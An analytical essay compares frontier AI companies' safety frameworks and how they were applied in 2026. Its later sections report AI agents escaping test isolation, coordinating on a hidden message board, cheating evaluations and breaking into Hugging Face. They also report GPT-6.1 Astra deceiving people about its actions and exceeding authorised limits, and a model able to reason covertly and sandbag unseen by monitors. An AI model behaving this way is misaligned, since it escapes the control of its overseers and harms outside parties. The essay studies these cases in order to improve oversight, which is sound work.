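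A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model externally. For the misuse levels, Google can keep developing the model and using it internally in the meantime if it considers the weights secure enough. If the critical level concerns automated AI research, Google also needs approval for high-risk internal uses, such as building its own security systems.

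Google recommends security levels for model weights, based on the RAND scale. For the misuse levels, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For the two research levels, it recommends RAND's third and fourth. But Google can accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if Google decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It also stresses that the fourth level won't do much good unless the whole industry adopts it.

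Google defines its misuse levels against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But when it judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable for release, it may also consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected.

### The lower tier and the problem of misalignment

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google has changed its treatment of this danger more than any other part of the framework. It first set exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning", which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes as warnings that a model is starting to think deceptively. In version 3.0, Google still called its misalignment levels illustrative and attached no criteria for accepting the risk.

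Version 3.1 has a single level, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches this level when it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then assess the risk periodically, including from internal use. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

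This level belongs to the Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier that Google introduced in April 2026 for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". The tier also has a level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomes the earlier trigger but complains that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The reviewer also finds the misalignment level vaguely defined, because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

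The definition's one strength is that Google must act when it can't rule the danger out, so weak tests lead to more caution, as they did under Anthropic's 2024 rules. Its place in the lower tier is harder to defend. Under this part of the framework, a model that might undermine human control needs a safety case only once it could also speed up AI research, yet a model could be good at evading oversight without being an outstanding researcher.

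### Outcomes at Meta, benchmarks at xAI

The table sets Google's current framework beside the 2025 versions of Meta's and xAI's, as METR and Stelling and colleagues describe them.

| | Google, April 2026 | Meta, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |
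| Basis of the thresholds | The minimum abilities needed for severe harm | Whether a model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Quantitative measures, with heavy use of benchmarks |
| Protection of weights | Recommended levels from "2+" to 4 | At the critical threshold, access only for a small number of experts | "Appropriate" standards, without details |
| Halting | No external release above a critical level until an internal body accepts the risk | Development stops if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk | xAI "may" temporarily shut the system down |
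| Who decides | An unnamed "governance function" | A leadership team | Not clearly defined |

Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then the scenarios that could produce each one, then the abilities a model would need. One such outcome is an attack, automated from start to finish, that takes over a company's fully updated and well-defended network. This method makes Meta's reasoning unusually easy to follow. Meta's promise to stop development is also the firmest of the three.

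The critical threshold is also hard to trigger, because a model reaches it only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario. A model arguably doesn't meet that condition if a rival's model can do the same thing. Two companies that released equally dangerous models in the same month could each cite the other's model to argue that its own was below the threshold. Meta's list does not include loss of control.

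xAI relied more on numbers. It set its tolerance for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, a tenth of the number of deaths in the British definition of catastrophe. Numbers let outsiders check a company against its own rule. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the thresholds for cyber capability in the company's February draft. When the final framework came out in August, those thresholds were gone.

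In the same revision, xAI replaced many uses of "would" with "may" and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. There may have been good reasons for the changes, since the earlier document was only a draft and a high benchmark score can overstate what a model would do in a real attack. But xAI did not clearly justify them. Google also removed a number when it published version 3.0 a month later. Its earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration in AI research, while the new one refers only to "historical rates".

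### A score for each framework

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries that have practised risk management for decades, including aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths. The researchers scored every framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two other researchers reviewed the scores, and the team published its reasons for all 780.

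Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause, and Google's is for version 3.0.

These figures are very low, but the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard that no AI company had promised to meet. It is more useful to compare each company with what its rivals already do. A company that copied the best existing answer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of those answers come from companies that are not at the frontier and may never have to act on them, so the 54% figure probably makes the industry look slightly better than it is.

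The gap is widest in governance, where the best answers combined score 75% and the median is 20%. Ten of the twelve companies explain at least moderately well how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But only Anthropic clearly describes a dedicated executive for risk, only G42 has a formal risk committee of managers, and seven companies don't mention internal audit. Banks and nuclear operators have long used such arrangements, and AI companies could adopt them without new science.

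In risk analysis, the best answers score only 39%. No company states what probability of a given harm it would accept or sets a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Measures against loss of control score lower, with a median of 6%, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies have an adoption problem in governance and an innovation problem in risk analysis. This distinction is useful because it separates what companies have left undone from what nobody yet knows how to do.

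The ranking deserves less weight. Three of the researchers had helped write the risk management proposal that the criteria come from, so the scores partly measure agreement with their own proposal. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5% because it covered a wider range of safety work.

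### What the text cannot show

The study measured whether a company had described a process, not how good the process was, so a framework can score well and still be useless if its thresholds are too high. The study also could not measure what companies actually did. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies normally report them.

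Google has in one respect done more than its framework requires. The framework contains no firm commitment to publish test results or bring in outside testers, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a model announced in September 2026, includes assessments against both tiers of capability level and a section on independent external testing. Google also gave the model first to trusted cyber defenders because it can find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*.

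Publishing more does not necessarily make a decision easier to check. The Argon report runs to 217 pages, but the commentator Zvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often could not tell what its scores meant. He also notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. In such cases the decision depends on how Google judges the remaining risk, and its framework is least specific about that judgment.

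### Are vague frameworks better than none?

Critics want the frameworks to be more specific, broader and more verifiable, and the evidence supports all three criticisms. Companies rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. No company now commits to a process for finding kinds of danger not already on its list, although OpenAI's first framework included one. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has followed its own rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came to similar conclusions about the lack of quantitative thresholds and standardised audits.

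Defenders reply that the frameworks are early versions and have spread good practice faster than any legislature could. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024 and twelve by the end of 2025, and lawmakers in Europe and California have since used the frameworks as a starting point. Companies seem to learn from each other. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, which closely resembles the schedule and safety buffer in Anthropic's original policy.

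But loopholes spread in the same way. OpenAI has a clause much like Anthropic's exception for when rivals are careless, and Google added one in September 2025. Such clauses encourage the race to the bottom that Anthropic's first policy was meant to avoid. The SaferAI researchers conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for experimenting inside a company than as promises outsiders could hold it to.

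Karnofsky judges an early version by whether the company keeps revising it and resolves the questions it left open. Google partly meets that test. In version 3.1, it turned an illustrative treatment of misalignment into a working rule, raised the security standard for misuse and included a short list of changes. On that evidence, the defenders' case is strongest for risk analysis, where a precise number today might be little more than a guess.

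Google's framework is too vague about who makes safety decisions. In February 2025 Google named three internal councils that could review these decisions. By September it had replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The governance section Google added in 2026 is a single paragraph and, as the GovAI reviewer points out, does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

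## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the GPT-6 Astra decision

OpenAI is clearer than Google about who makes safety decisions, and it has already had to apply the top level of its framework. On 1 September 2026 it announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later.

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and the second, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. The company applied the second version's thresholds to Astra.

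### Which risks OpenAI tracks

The framework covers only "severe harm", by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace how the capability would lead to the harm. It must also be measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

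Three categories qualify, each with two levels.

| Category | High: the model can... | Critical: the model can... |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making known threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
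| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Fully automate AI research, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI must protect such a model against theft during development and have effective safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. It must also halt development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not specified them, and the framework's appendix describes safeguards only for High models.

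The measurability criterion excludes some serious dangers from the tracked categories because nobody can test for them well yet. OpenAI puts these in "research categories", which include models copying themselves and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). These categories have no thresholds of their own, but some add requirements once a model is High or Critical in a tracked category.

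OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that it did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks need a response from society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi replies that such a response may be necessary but doesn't excuse OpenAI from watching for the danger.

### Who decides, and what a rival can change

Before a major release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which can order deeper tests by experts. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone doesn't establish that the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the group also reviews the safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. A committee of the board oversees the process,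 and the board can reverse the decision.

The GovAI reviewer wanted this kind of answer from Google, but it isn't very reassuring. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group for one-year terms and can decide without it, so only the board can stop a chief executive who is set on a launch. The standard is also loose, because safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that without a stated level of assurance this "isn't much of a commitment".

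OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition would keep two companies that both followed this rule from lowering their safeguards step by step in response to each other, because the one with weaker safeguards could never cite the other as an excuse. But the clause gives OpenAI the most freedom when a rival has no safeguards at all. The condition then requires little, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The test of overall risk doesn't help much either, because a second dangerous model may add little risk once an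 unguarded one is public.

OpenAI publicly justified releasing Astra by citing its own safeguards and did not invoke this clause. Even when the clause is not invoked, the advisory group considers rivals' models when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### From High to Critical in seven months

In April 2025, OpenAI judged its o3 and o4-mini models to be below High in all three categories. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without claiming proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

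A High rating in cybersecurity required protection against theft, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or internal use that involved tools. OpenAI had written the misalignment rule, which addresses this kind of danger, more than a year before the break-in, though it is debatable whether an evaluation counts as large-scale internal use.

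Astra was not involved in the break-in. On 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

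It is debatable whether the framework required more than this. Under the framework, a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development. The duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had. On a stricter reading, a company that can't rule out Critical should act as though the model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with its level-3 safeguards in 2025.

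By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, which it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Because its training data might have included some of the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, Astra found new flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

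This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, although the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described only a few. The company either had more evidence than it published or chose to be cautious, and both would be good reasons to make the designation.

The framework now required safeguards against malicious users and against the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring would have to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also ran a test modelled on the July break-in, with production safeguards off, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

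OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The standard version refuses advanced security work, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got access to those functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also mistakenly stop ordinary users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

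### Did the framework constrain OpenAI?

This is hard to answer because OpenAI would surely have tightened its security after the July break-in with or without a framework. For instance, it had paused some reinforcement-learning training (in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks because of the incident.

One measure can be traced to the Critical threshold. OpenAI's new monitoring system covered training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, because Astra might be Critical, the company extended it to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. But by November the company was monitoring all internal deployments of frontier models that use tools, so the threshold may only have made the change happen sooner.

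OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements, which was not the halt the framework describes. It wrote those requirements under time pressure and judged for itself when it had met them. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before declaring that Astra was Critical. The release began 27 days after OpenAI first told the public that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

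Karnofsky worried that under Anthropic's old policy, a company facing a mandatory halt would be tempted to decide that its model was below the threshold. OpenAI resisted that temptation, but its safeguards were ready by 1 September, so the declaration caused it little disruption. OpenAI deserves more credit for its 7 August announcement, which came early and interrupted the company's own work.

The framework probably made OpenAI act faster and more openly on a danger it would have had to address anyway. California's attorney general takes a much harsher view of the company and sued it in November, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Astra decision can't settle which view is right, because OpenAI had safeguards it considered adequate within weeks. The framework would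 face a harder test if safeguards were a year away and a rival was about to release a similar model.

### When a model can hide what it is thinking

Some of Astra's safeguards depend on reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that such monitoring is less reliable than it was with Sol.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release and found that it could do far more reasoning than Sol without writing anything down. Working this way, Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that would take a person 31 minutes. Sol reached the same success rate only on problems that would take a person under four minutes. Astra was also much better at controlling its written reasoning. It followed instructions about the content of that reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, although its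 control weakened over longer stretches.

The institute concluded that Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring. It did not test whether the model does so, and it did not have enough time to finish testing Astra as an agent. It also warned that the maths result might be inflated if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

In OpenAI's own experiments, its monitors missed most cases in which researchers had told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it. The company concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors that could also see the model's actions did better in some other tests.

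A low test score is weaker evidence of low capability if the model could have scored low on purpose, which is a problem for any framework built on capability thresholds. OpenAI relied partly on test results when it placed Astra below High in self-improvement and below Critical in biology. There is no evidence that Astra chose to score low on its own, since it had been told to hide its ability in the sandbagging tests.

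Under the framework, evaluators must overcome sandbagging or assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. OpenAI does something similar for refusals. On one biology test, it counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% warning level. Evaluators can't correct for deliberate wrong answers in the same way because, unlike refusals, they look like honest mistakes.

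### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the new model was more deceptive than Astra and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe.

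The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it work through obstacles. Persistence makes an agent more useful but may also lead it to bypass restrictions.

No capability threshold triggered this decision. Astra was already at Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest level, so the levels can't distinguish a Critical model that respects its limits from one that doesn't. Its later flagship models will probably all be Critical too. From now on, the important decisions will be about how those models behave and how well OpenAI can contain them.

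The framework does allow OpenAI to argue that a High or Critical model is safe to deploy because it reliably follows instructions and avoids harm, and the results for GPT-6.1 would have weakened that argument. But the company can rely on monitoring or restricted permissions instead, and the framework sets no minimum standard of honesty. OpenAI did not present the decision as an application of the framework. According to Zvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated it as the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users.

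Companies had good reasons to start with capability. Capability tests measure the worst a model could do, while behaviour tests measure what it is likely to do, which may change with the setting. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card on 9 September that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

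These are reasons to keep capability thresholds, but GPT-6.1 Astra shows that thresholds alone are not enough, because behaviour can get worse from one version to the next while the capability level stays the same. A written rule could block a new model's release until it is at least as honest as the last one and respects its limits at least as well. OpenAI in effect applied such a rule in September, though it was not obliged to.

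The decision was also less disruptive than halting development. OpenAI will investigate what went wrong and use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

### The revision that OpenAI promised

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026 the company said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company was also working on a framework for safety cases in late September.

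On 18 November, OpenAI described its new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by then. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It has also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that includes loss of control among its risk tiers, and has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems.

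These procedures address much of what the capability levels miss. But OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every covered deployment. This could just be loose wording, but outsiders can't tell whether the group's review is still mandatory until OpenAI publishes the revised framework.

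## The Hugging Face incident and safety cases

OpenAI introduced these procedures after some of its own agents attacked another company during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models, chiefly a research model it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments, but they got onto the internet, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed any of this. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the evaluation, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

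The damage was modest. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Some agents declined to take part. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Most of the safeguards that might have prevented it applied only to released products.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had more than six weeks of warning. In late May, an internal team saw that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found and restarted the evaluations. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, and nobody had yet worked out what it meant for containment.

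The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach the next day and disclosed this on 21 July.

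Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's technical report as an account of warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The two failures need different remedies. Better monitoring helps with signs that nobody sees, but somebody did see the message board in May. OpenAI had an incident response plan but no rule that tied this danger sign to a response. It has since been writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

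### Rules for release and rules for testing

The table shows which of OpenAI's safeguards covered the July evaluations.

| Safeguard or rule | What it covered before the incident | In the July evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Production system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic review of agents' actions | Released products | Off |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents | Off |
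| Isolated environments | Certain training runs and evaluations | On, but the agents got out |
| The Preparedness Framework's safeguards against misalignment | Large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity | Unclear whether an evaluation counts |
| The Frontier Governance Framework | Released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get round oversight | Unclear |

OpenAI switched off some of these safeguards because a model that refuses to attack anything will look harmless in a dangerous-capability evaluation. But the evaluations a protocol requires can then be among the most dangerous things a company does, because they give a highly capable model an aggressive goal and few safeguards. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, its production set-up reduced a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

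That reason doesn't apply to monitoring. A system that only watches the agents and alerts staff doesn't affect their scores, so OpenAI could have measured the same capabilities with its monitors running. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The research model was also never going to be released to the public. A protocol that requires a decision only before release would not have required one for this model, however dangerous it became.

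### Similar incidents at Anthropic

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that other frontier companies' models have also escaped their safeguards during testing. The best documented cases are Anthropic's. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

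The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. These models didn't have to break out of anything, so the incidents are weaker evidence of dangerous ability than OpenAI's. But the failure of protocol was at least as bad, since Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident.

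Anthropic first told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That explanation is hard to accept on its own, because Claude Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in a test where Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

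### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let workloads resume one at a time. It quarantined the weights of the research model and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and had not restarted it by 26 August. By then it had concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity, which gave it a second reason for caution.

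In August OpenAI also adopted a rule for pausing agent activity. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default, and nobody has to prove that an agent is dangerous before interrupting an expensive run.

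Soon afterwards, on 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, 11 days had passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to their discovery. OpenAI had become much better at detecting escapes, but two months of work on isolation had not prevented this one.

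This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In November the company set out a stricter rule. It now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It cuts whole computing clusters off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The rule is closer to a red line than to an if-then commitment because it doesn't depend on a model's score on a capability test.

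OpenAI has published two encouraging figures about its new controls. When it replayed the recorded activity from July with the expanded monitoring in place, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also says it can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. No outsider appears to have verified either figure.

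The replay probably overstates how well the system works. While investigating the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour the agents had shown. If the replayed system benefited from those improvements, its success is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar behaviour. The September incident is better evidence because OpenAI did not know in advance what the model would do.

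The time people take to decide matters more than the 35 seconds the shutdown takes. With an alert after 30 minutes, up to 30 more minutes for the responders and the 35-second shutdown, OpenAI would have stopped the July agents about an hour after their escape. Those agents took 30 hours to reach Hugging Face, but if each generation worked twice as fast as the last, the fifth generation after them would take less than an hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

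These pauses are also relevant to the argument about whether one company should pause alone. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because competitors would carry on. OpenAI paused twice without such a promise and still released a leading model in September. But both pauses were short, and OpenAI itself decided when to end them.

### What a safety case is

Monitoring helps once a model has started to misbehave, whereas a safety case is supposed to show beforehand that an activity is safe enough to begin. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

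A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For a training run, the claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. The argument could be that harm would require the model to attempt something dangerous, escape its environment and avoid being stopped, and that each of these is unlikely. The evidence would include records of the model's behaviour, the results of attacks on the environment and tests of the monitors. A reviewer can then reject a particular step, for example because the attacks used a weaker model than the one in training.

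A safety case differs from a capability threshold mainly in the burden of proof. Under a simple threshold, a company may continue unless a test detects danger. With a safety case, it must give a positive reason for continuing, much as Anthropic's 2024 rules required when a test was inconclusive. A safety case can also cover behaviour and containment, which capability levels leave out, so it could have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problem was its behaviour.

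*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI took up the idea for its training runs after the July break-in.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published its initial guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning on 29 September, while its second pause was still in force. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

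Alignment training should make a model less likely to attempt anything dangerous. The main concern is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. In one training run that contributed to the July research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. OpenAI therefore recommends having AI agents and human reviewers clean up the training tasks, and penalising models that exploit the test environment.

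Impossible tasks make the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An agent that earns nothing for admitting that it can't solve a task has a reason to try increasingly drastic methods. OpenAI is now also rewarding agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

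The guidelines also say that the automated graders, which decide the rewards, should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader punished bad thoughts, the model might learn to leave them out of its reasoning while behaving just as badly, and the monitors would have less evidence of the bad behavior.

Containment should hold even if alignment training fails. Developers should repeatedly attack their own test environments using versions of the model taken from the training run, subject to a safety analysis. They should also attack every service the model could reach. Using the model's own versions addresses a weakness of ordinary security testing, in which the testers may be less skilled than the model they are trying to contain.

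For the last part, monitoring, OpenAI recommends a live system that catches nearly all misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run. Developers should also keep the agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators have a reliable record.

The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. On a narrow reading, they would not have covered the July evaluations either, but they would have covered the training runs in May and June where the unauthorised messages first appeared. The procedures that OpenAI described in November are broader and also cover deployment.

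In September OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. By November it said it had introduced them. The guidelines describe good practice but don't specify how much evidence is enough, so a company could follow all of them and still be unsure whether to continue.

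### Anthropic's argument on misalignment, claim by claim

A fuller example is the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. The section assesses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight pathways by which this could happen. For instance, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant flaws in code for a future model to exploit, or copy its own weights to outside computers.

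Anthropic separates misalignment that it already knows about from two kinds that it might have missed. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the reasoning is roughly

risk = chance that it exists × harm if nobody intervenes × chance that nobody stops it

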